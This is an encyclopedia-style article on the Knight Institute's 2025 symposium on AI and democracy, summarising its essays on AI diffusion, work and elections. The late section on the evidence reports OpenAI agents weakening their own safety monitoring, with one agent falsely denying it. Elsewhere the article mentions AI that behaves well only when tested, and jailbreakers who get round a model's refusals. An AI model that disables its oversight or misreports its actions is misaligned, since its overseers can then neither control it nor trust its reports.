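# The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms

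## How the symposium was set up and what it asked

The Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms was a public conference on the risks that advanced AI poses to democracy and on ways of using AI that might support it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University held it in New York on April 10 and 11, 2025, in collaboration with the philosopher Seth Lazar. The institute had invited scholars in 2024 to write papers for it, and began publishing the finished essays on its website in April 2025.

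The institute is named after the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. It is an independent nonprofit and, according to *Our Mission*, defends those freedoms in the digital age through lawsuits, research, policy advocacy and public education. Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation established it in 2016, and Columbia announced at the time that each would contribute $5 million for operations and $25 million for the endowment.

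### The organisers and the commission

Lazar is a professor at the Australian National University, where he leads a laboratory on the normative philosophy of computing. He previously worked on the ethics of war, self-defence and risk, according to his institute profile, *Seth Lazar*. In August 2024 the institute appointed him Senior AI Advisor for the coming academic year, to bring together AI researchers, companies, civil society groups and policymakers to address the risks to democracy. The press statement, *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024), already described plans for a closed workshop in the autumn and a public symposium in the spring. Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, runs its conferences and publications and has organised eight major symposia with its visiting scholars, according to her profile, *Katy Glenn Bass*. Lazar and Glenn Bass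 selected the papers together, with help from other staff and scholars.

The call for abstracts was open to any discipline, though the organisers said they would favour papers that combined several. Applicants had until September 20, 2024 to submit abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words. The institute expected to choose 12 to 16 papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words and to notify their authors by the end of September. Drafts were due on October 25. The workshop was planned for November 18 and 19, and participants would read one another's drafts beforehand and criticise them in private. Authors would then revise, preferably early enough for peer review and another round of changes before April.

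The institute offered $6,000 per paper, which co-authors would split, and covered hotels and travel for both meetings. Authors could republish their work in a journal or elsewhere.

The call also listed twelve confirmed participants, with more to come. Most were academics, among them the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Hoda Heidari, the economist Daniel Susskind and the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Spencer Overton. Tino Cuéllar came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, M.H. Tessler from the AI company Google DeepMind and Sydney Levine from the Allen Institute for AI. The other two were Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Lazar. All except Levine, Nelson and Overton later wrote or co-wrote published essays.

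### The argument of the call

In their call, the organisers started from the premise that it had become feasible to build AI agents able to take consequential actions without direct human supervision. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using a language model to plan and adapt. Much earlier AI was narrow, built for one task such as ranking posts or recognising faces. A general-purpose AI system can serve many tasks, and the leading example is the large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to interpret and produce language. By 2024, developers were building these models into agents.

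The organisers thought such systems might damage democratic freedoms, by which they meant the civil and political liberties that democracies protect, plus the right to stable, functioning democratic institutions. Under the second part of this definition, people could lose some of their freedom if their legislature lost the capacity to control a handful of very rich companies, even if every citizen was still free to speak and vote.

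The organisers named five kinds of preconditions for democratic freedoms: epistemic, economic, infrastructural, institutional and cultural. The epistemic worry was that, as people turn to AI assistants to sort through misinformation and machine-made junk, a few assistants could become single points of failure and control over what citizens can know. Economically, advanced AI could concentrate wealth and computing power in corporations that democracies then struggle to govern, and cause upheaval and conflict over resources. Democracies also depend on computer networks, which would become less stable if AI helped attackers more than defenders. Democratic institutions protect civil liberties that state and corporate surveillance already erodes, and the organisers expected AI to extend that surveillance. The cultural danger was a loss of social cohesion, because AI companions might radicalise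 people individually and mass job losses might make extremist ideas more attractive.

The organisers offered uneven evidence for these proposed mechanisms. On network security, they cited a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues on language-model agents that hack websites by themselves, and a more hopeful 2018 article by the security expert Bruce Schneier. They cited nothing for radicalisation by AI companions or for the prediction that AI would concentrate power. They acknowledged that research progress might plateau and that social effects would depend on many intervening factors, but argued for acting anyway because nobody can prevent a threat without first anticipating it.

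They called the work "sociotechnical AI safety", which means studying and reducing AI risks by looking at AI systems together with the people, institutions and incentives around them. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in a laboratory test could still weaken a democracy if most citizens got their news through it and one company decided which stories it omitted. A test of the model alone would miss this danger, which comes from how many people depend on the chatbot and who controls it.

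The phrase set the symposium apart from two habits in AI research: treating safety as an engineering property of the model, and concentrating on remote catastrophes. Lazar wanted researchers to look "somewhat over the horizon" without becoming absorbed in what lay far beyond it. In a 2023 article in *Science*, which the call cited, he and Nelson had already asked on whose terms AI safety should proceed. There was also a practical motive, since Lazar's appointment was meant to help a young field take shape, and a symposium with paid papers is one way to do that. The heading was so broad that it ruled out very little. The organisers welcomed papers on litigation, civil liability, investigative journalism, market design and model testing, and did not rank these topics.

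They did sort their questions into four groups:

- **Aims.** What would it mean for AI to be safe in a democracy, and which freedoms should a society full of AI try to realise? How could the wider public help to set those ideals, and how could it keep meaningful control of AI systems?
- **Threats.** How credible are the fears about generative AI and the digital public sphere, the online spaces where people get news, argue and form political opinions? What might agents do to the ways citizens learn and associate, and how could researchers put more precise probabilities on any of this?
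- **Interventions.** Which designs, evaluations, laws, market rules or social norms would reduce the risks?
- **Methods.** What does research of this kind need in order to happen at all, and what is wrong with the existing field of AI safety?

The organisers invited some dissent within these groups. In the group on threats, they asked whether the fears were overblown, either because democracies have their own ways of absorbing rapid technological change or because the real dangers to democracy have deeper causes than any passing technology. In the group on methods, they invited proposals to replace sociotechnical AI safety altogether. Some authors did raise doubts, most prominently Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology".

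### The two days in April

Columbia Engineering co-sponsored the public event. It had worked with the institute before, when Glenn Bass moderated a session at a February 2024 symposium on generative AI, according to Columbia Engineering's programme. The 2025 event had seven panels and was held in Columbia's Lee C. Bollinger Forum, with a livestream. The institute's event page, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025), describes the panels, and Sobieski (2025) copied their titles and running order into an email to a civic technology group.

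The opening panel, "Regulating AI in a Time of Democratic Upheaval", started from the premise that liberal democracies had almost agreed on how to regulate narrow AI when ChatGPT arrived and general-purpose AI took over the debate. The panel was about how regulation should adapt while the world order was also shifting. "AI Agents' Democratic and Economic Impacts" was based on a prediction that language models would change society mainly by powering agents, and much less through the text they generate. "Evaluation and Design of Safe AI" applied the sociotechnical argument to how models are tested and built. The first day closed with "Using AI to Enhance Democracy", on whether AI can help polarised citizens reach agreement.

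On the second day, "Reframing AI in the Digital Public Sphere" covered whether general-purpose AI could serve the online public sphere better than narrow AI had. The organisers thought narrow AI had shaped that sphere more than it had any other social institution, mostly for the worse. A panel on freedom of expression and democratic backsliding followed, and then "Transitions to Transformative AI", on how societies could build resilience to far more radical change that might come within the decade.

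Reisman (2025), who attended, describes some of the discussion in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, 'Who Does It Serve?'*. Lazar spoke of agents that would complement democratic deliberation without replacing it. Kevin Feng, co-author of an essay on agents, said that AI is most useful to people who know concretely what they want, whereas democracy exists for situations in which nobody has a definite answer and people must still find a way forward together. Overton accepted that AI may help to bridge opposing views but saw moral and practical reasons to preserve some disagreement. That is a difficulty for anyone who measures a deliberation tool by how much agreement it produces. Reisman thought that no single organising principle emerged, and he proposed his own, that AI should serve the people who use it.

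The two keynote speakers were Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, on the first day, and Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard scholar of protest movements, on the second. The institute has a recording of Buchanan's talk in its *Video* collection. The transcript of Chenoweth's talk, published as *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), is the fullest record of any contribution to the event apart from the essays.

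Chenoweth noted that over the past 125 years, mass movements that tried to topple a regime or win independence succeeded about twice as often when they relied on strikes, boycotts and protests as when they took up arms. In the last ten years, the success rate of unarmed movements has fallen especially fast. Armed movements have become less successful too, so a loss of faith in peaceful protest cannot be the whole explanation. Chenoweth argued that governments have learned from one another how to defeat both kinds of movement.

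Chenoweth argued that successful movements attract people from every part of society and win over those a ruler depends on, such as police and business leaders. They also make violent repression backfire and vary their tactics. Autocrats have responded by training and paying their security forces to stay loyal, flooding the media with propaganda, jailing selected individuals where they might once have shot at crowds, and setting social groups against one another. Chenoweth thought AI was already helping rulers do all of this except keep their forces loyal, and concluded that movements should not leave the technology to governments and companies.

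The suggested uses were mapping who supports a regime, drafting outreach material, translating, preparing legal documents, spotting security threats and testing a plan before anyone risks arrest. The most concrete example came from Russia, where a group in 2018 used an algorithm to search footage from polling-station cameras and found hundreds of cases of people stuffing ballot boxes. There was too much footage for people to review themselves, but the system was built to recognise only one kind of movement, so the case is little evidence of what a general-purpose assistant could do for an organiser.

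Chenoweth, who professed to know very little about AI, acknowledged several weaknesses in the proposal. Activists who type their plans into a commercial chatbot may be handing them to a company with no commitment to human rights. A coaching tool would learn mostly from 125 years of campaigns, whose lessons may no longer apply. Slow, messy deliberation is part of what makes a movement democratic, so AI can at most free up time for it. Chenoweth also called for a way to assess whether such tools help movements at all. The evidence for the decline in success rates is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the remedy. The decline also began well before chatbots were widely used, so AI could at most have contributed to it late.

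### The published essays

The Knight First Amendment Institute's project page lists twelve essays, the low end of the range given in the call. Eleven titles on the institute's other pages fit the project, including Lazar's "Anticipatory AI Ethics," which probably belongs to it. Some of the dates below are ranges inferred from the order of the institute's general list of its AI work, *Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to run from newest to oldest. Two later pieces by symposium authors are not part of the series: "AI as Social Technology" by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, which belongs to the institute's *Occasional Papers*, and a commentary by Kapoor and Narayanan on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention.

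- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, "AI as Normal Technology": April 2025. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced a talk on the "new paper" for April 17.
- Daniel Susskind, "What Will Remain for People to Do?": between April and August 2025.
- Lujain Ibrahim, Saffron Huang, Umang Bhatt and colleagues, "Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems": between April and August 2025.
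- Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents": between April and August 2025.
- M.H. Tessler, Georgina Evans, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, "Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?": between April and August 2025.
- Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, *Don't Panic Yet*, on generative AI and elections: 2025.
- Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, *AI and Democratic Publics*: August 2025.
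- Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*: September 2025.
- Seth Lazar, "Anticipatory AI Ethics": by September 2025.
- Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert, Seth Lazar and colleagues, "The AI Power Disparity Index": October 2025 or later, judging by its place in the publication list of Lazar's MINT Lab.
- Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang, "A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies": October 2025 or later.

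## Two essays on the pace of change and the future of work

Many of the fears in the organisers' call depend on how quickly AI changes the economy and how much work it leaves to people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the change to take decades and people to stay in control of it. The economist Daniel Susskind does not predict how fast it will happen, and asks what people could still do for a living if machines became better than them at everything.

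### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" on April 15, 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for enormous effects. They describe today's AI as a tool, not something like a separate species, and predict that it will remain a tool for the foreseeable future. They also argue that it should be treated as one, because people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A reader could accept the description of 2025's chatbots and still doubt the prediction, which Narayanan and Kapoor offer as the median outcome without attaching probabilities.

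The prediction about pace depends on a distinction between methods, applications and adoption. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Companies turn these methods into applications. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use an application, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, often with changes to laws, norms and the structure of firms. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used programming as an example. The language model is the method, an AI code editor is the application, and early adoption consists of individuals making simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not suddenly change the economy.

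Their main historical example comes from the economist Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos made little difference to productivity statistics. Electricity brought no substantial gains until factory owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms could learn to do this only by experimenting, industry by industry.

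Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer during testing but was no help in practice. In ordinary office work, habit limits how quickly AI spreads. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

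The authors also think that test scores encourage people to expect too much too soon. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised knowledge. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, has no single right answer and is much harder to test, yet automating it would change the profession far more.

### Control and risk

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks, from power, the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but argue that people can still limit a system's power by deciding what it is allowed to act on. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards monitoring machines. They think market forces will drive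 most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

In their view, operators can control an AI system by auditing it before use, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, restricting its access to what a task needs, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Engineers already use most of these methods elsewhere. They argue that control does not require engineers to give a model reliably good values, or a person to approve every action, which would either waste the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

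The authors apply this reasoning to several kinds of risk. They argue that developers and the organisations that deploy AI should be responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives fall short. Arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety, have occurred before in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and regulators ended them by making companies bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But the authors admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

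"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or phishing, and only the sender knows which. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work whatever the sender's purpose, so the essay says the main defences belong outside the model. Misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, could be catastrophic in theory, but the essay calls this risk speculative because the true probability may be zero. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

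The comparison supports more research but gives little reason to worry less in the meantime, since the astronomers took the asteroid seriously until they had measured its path. The authors also argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. That argument does not apply to a system that behaves well only during testing. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

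They think AI's harms and benefits both come from deployment, so they prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, and it fails if one powerful model leaks or a rival learns to build one cheaply.

### Objections and replies

The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon far surpasses human abilities, and readers have treated the two as competing views. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that its progress faces speed limits, and that "speculative" risks deserve low priority.

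In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's first 100 million users, often cited as evidence that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies because they arrived in about two months, were mostly curious early adopters. They said that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Access is also a poor measure of use. Almost a year after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. This is good evidence that deployment and diffusion differ, but it does not show that diffusion takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting them automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove a barrier very quickly.

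Another objection is that AI may speed up its own development, with each generation helping to build a better one, until institutions have no time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system does not remove obstacles outside it, such as the need to run clinical trials or persuade a hospital to change its routines. They also see obstacles within AI research, including computing costs and researchers' tendency to pursue the same fashionable ideas. Alexander regards self-improvement as central to the dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in the original essay. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. In another 2025 follow-up, they called for early-warning systems to detect it.

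The name has also drawn criticism. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the essay as predicting systems that could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and called "normal" the wrong word for that. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect (2025), showed how strange existing systems already are. When the chatbot Grok inserted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, outsiders could not tell whether an engineer had caused it or Grok's own explanation was false. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, admired the name partly because people would misinterpret it in constructive ways.

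In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that normal technologies can be unpredictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They meant only to reject the idea that AI is an exception to everything known about technology. They describe their core claim, that a long causal chain separates AI's capabilities from its social effects, as almost tautological. That makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, though evidence can count against their more specific predictions about adoption, jobs and control.

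### The evidence by late 2026

AI capabilities have risen sharply since the essay appeared. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). That counts against the authors' suggestion that herding and computing costs might slow progress in methods. It does not contradict their main argument, because they said effects would be gradual however fast methods improved.

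Later evidence has supported their distrust of benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level on one.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that AI agents at Anthropic could reduce ten measurable faults in small models, using methods that worked better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed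 with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. So far this looks like the gradual automation of research that Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but automation has gone far enough to make AI self-improvement the most serious threat to their forecast.

Adoption varies greatly between sectors. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. Medicine is moving more cautiously. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot, begun in October, that lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves each prescription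 for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The contrast fits the authors' account of why speeds differ, since programmers can easily test and undo their work and doctors often cannot, but it also suggests that "decades" is too slow for software.

Employment has not suddenly collapsed, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that economic effects will be gradual, but 20 months of data cannot confirm a forecast about decades. Stable overall employment is also little comfort to people who cannot get a first job. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting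 young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

They made one unusually precise prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. On questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals led the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025 (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The prediction has held so far. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, as they believe, the bots should level off at about this point. A clear lead for the bots in the next few rounds would be strong evidence against the prediction.

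The claim about control has held up less well over the past year. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), the company described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on monitoring as a way to control AI without dependable alignment. OpenAI discovered what had happened, so control did not fail completely, but their remark that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard now looks too confident.

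### The dispute over slowing AI down

Readers who accept the economic argument often reject the one about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. Safety therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

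They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary democratic procedures. Nuclear nonproliferation was expensive but partly enforceable, because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Governments would have to control which models companies release, and perhaps what researchers publish, to gain a few months. They would rather spend the money on finding software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that their biggest difficulty is political, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate over years, and the United States government has so far done little of this.

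Pressure for stronger measures grew soon after. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for government power to block their release, according to the Indian news outlet Public TV (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory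 capture".

Amodei's plan is only partly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's test. It is precautionary, but Congress would have to pass it in the ordinary way. A developer whose system escaped control would also be responsible for the harm, unlike one whose product a criminal had misused. The two sides roughly agree on how much delay restrictions can achieve. Amodei thinks a few months between generations matter because AI may soon accelerate its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor think a delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to repair their systems, and they accept that tests before release could help with that.

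### What work would remain

Susskind has worked in the British government and wrote *A World Without Work* (2020), according to his institute profile. In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025), he assumes that machines will eventually perform every economically useful task more productively than people, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Economists have repeatedly been wrong about which tasks machines could never do. He therefore asks why people might keep some tasks even if machines could do them more productively, rather than looking for tasks machines can't do.

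One reason is comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should specialise in the work that requires them to give up the least valuable alternatives. Even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should play football, because an hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income.

Some invented figures show how this applies to machines. Suppose that in one hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 10 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook one meal. The machine is better at both. But each meal it cooks costs 10 contracts, whereas a meal cooked by a person costs only one. With one machine and ten people, a town that wants 10 meals can produce them in two ways:

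| Who cooks | Meals | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 10 | 10 |
| The ten people | 10 | 100 |

It makes sense for the people to cook, but they could earn very little. If a machine costs $1 an hour to hire, it can cook a meal for 10 cents, so nobody who cares only about the meal will pay a person more than 10 cents for an hour's cooking. Susskind accepts that comparative advantage guarantees some efficient use for human labour but not a living wage, and economic models differ on whether wages would rise or collapse.

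Customers may also prefer a human to a machine. Computers have long beaten every human at chess, yet the game remains hugely popular because people enjoy watching other people test their limits. Some buyers value a hand-made suit because of how it was made, and a dying patient may want someone who can feel their suffering as well as recognise it. These preferences could support better-paid work, since customers would be paying for something a machine cannot supply. But tastes change. Few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far more likely to save their life, and audiences might even come to prefer art by AI.

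Finally, people may believe that a human being ought to do certain things, such as sentence a criminal or decide to fire a weapon. Susskind thinks this reason lasts only if it doesn't depend on results. People who want a human judge because humans explain their decisions better will have to reconsider once a machine explains them better. They won't have to if they believe that only a person may judge another person, though much better results from machines would test even that belief.

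Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to new tasks as machines take over old ones, and they expect businesses to keep human supervisors because supervised AI works better. Susskind, by contrast, argues that no economic law ensures that enough new tasks will appear, and that businesses will keep supervisors only as long as they improve results. He gives the example of chess, where a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for a time, until the human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation that most work does not need.

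## Essays on elections, AI mediation and democratic publics

One of the seven panels was about a conflict between AI safety and free speech. Companies train language models to refuse some requests and to answer others cautiously. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's description of the panel, they do this partly to avoid lawsuits and public embarrassment, and the training affects what users can express. A comedian who asks for a crude sketch about a president may get a polite refusal, and a campaigner who wants the best case for an unpopular policy may get a page of qualifications. The institute was also thinking of "jailbreakers", who word their requests to get round a model's restrictions.

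The First Amendment restrains the American government, not private companies, so a company's chatbot can refuse a request without violating it. A government could order companies to loosen their rules, but that would give officials a say in what models write about politics, including about the officials themselves. The organisers took this danger seriously because they saw politicians interfering with the content and methods of research on AI risks while authoritarianism was rising. They wanted the panel to look for a way to make AI safe while protecting users from control by either companies or governments. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in December 2025, DiResta, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed a new report on how AI models handle contested speech.

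One of the three published essays on political speech is about whether AI-made material misleads voters, and the other two are about whether AI can help citizens who disagree.

### "Don't Panic (Yet)"

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, wrote *Don't Panic Yet* for the symposium at the invitation of Lazar and Glenn Bass. They argue that in broadly democratic countries, generative AI had little influence on the 2024 elections and is unlikely to have an outsized influence on later ones. The argument grew out of an earlier article for MIT Technology Review.

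Most of their case rests on research that predates chatbots. Campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet political advertising changes few minds. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, added nine of their own, and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and detected only small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

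False material can affect an election only if someone makes it, voters see it, and it changes what they think or do. AI makes the first step easier, but the internet already holds far more falsehood than anyone reads, and a small minority who go looking for it account for most of the consumption. Simon and Altay therefore think that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. They think better quality adds little because an old photograph with a false caption is usually good enough for someone who already wants to believe it. They also think people judge a video mainly by its source, so a blurry phone clip from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

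Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader were persuasive, but not measurably more so than generic ones. Many commentators had feared that AI would write a different message for every voter. To do that, campaigns would need accurate, recent data on each voter, and would still have to pay a platform to deliver the messages. In 2024, most American campaign teams used AI for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails.

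Simon and Altay are less sure about people who get their news from chatbots. In February 2024, journalists and researchers asked five models about the American election and found that the answers were often inaccurate. Only 7% of respondents in a 2025 survey of 46 markets used generative AI for news, but the figure was rising. Simon and Altay compare a chatbot's mistake to one made by a friend, which people usually deal with easily. They concede that the harm would be greater if people spent time with chatbots instead of better sources.

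They also doubt that people will adopt the politics of an AI companion, because partners in long relationships seldom change each other's views. This is weak evidence, since people tend to choose partners who already agree with them and few spouses try to change how the other votes.

### What happened in 2024

The elections of 2024 gave researchers a chance to count. The figures that Simon and Altay collected are consistently low:

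| Election | What researchers or companies counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Material that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | A media-literacy group's collection of election misinformation | About 6% |
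| Several countries | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms | Less than 1% |

The most alarming case came from Slovakia in 2023. Two days before the parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. His pro-Russian rival won, but nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Nadal and Jančárik, who studied the episode, thought that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explained both the recording's popularity and the election result.

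These counts measure how often people noticed AI in misleading material, not how it affected voters. Fact-checkers can identify a clumsy deepfake more easily than an ordinary-looking paragraph written by a model, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. Simon and Altay argue that a mass change of votes would have appeared as a gap between polls and results, and they claim only to have ruled out strong effects. In a very close contest, AI could still decide the winner through an effect too small for pollsters to detect.

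Many people had expected a catastrophe. In one survey of eight countries, 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content, and in another survey, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. Simon and Altay see this alarm as part of an old pattern, which the psychologist Amy Orben has called the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". They argue that technology companies profit from the belief that their products have great power over people, and that journalists and academics get more attention for bold claims than for careful ones. Computer scientists became the leading voices on social questions outside their expertise, while politicians wanted to be seen to act before the technology became entrenched. People also tend to think others are more gullible than themselves. But Simon and Altay accept that some of the alarm came from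 people who had watched governments use digital tools against them.

Explaining why people worry does not show that they are wrong, so the argument still depends on the evidence about persuasion and use. Simon and Altay make a more practical point about the harm that alarm can do. Attention to deepfakes can crowd out attention to purges of voter rolls, intimidation of election officials and attacks on the press. Loosely written laws against AI misinformation can restrict legitimate speech, and constant warnings may lead voters to distrust an honest result. They also allow that the warnings may have done some good by making people more vigilant.

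### Slower dangers and newer experiments

Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, agree that attention should move on from the 2024 elections, but they focus on other dangers of AI. They warn that attempts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy. For instance, a legislator might stop meeting constituents and instead consult a model's estimate of what they think. They also expect AI to concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and economic trends in media and technology to further weaken trustworthy sources of information.

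Their prediction about the media bears directly on "Don't Panic (Yet)", in which Simon and Altay expect voters to withstand large numbers of fakes because most people rely on a few news sources they trust. If chatbots use news organisations' work to answer readers' questions, and readers no longer visit the organisations themselves, those organisations may lose the income they need to verify information. Simon and Altay also list this possibility, and note that nobody has yet demonstrated it. Counting deepfakes in each election would not reveal it.

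Newer experiments also suggest that conversation with AI is more persuasive than advertising. Simon and Altay already knew of studies in which talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories or their prejudice against undocumented immigrants. They were somewhat reassured that the chatbot in the conspiracy study did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggested that models persuade best when the facts support their arguments.

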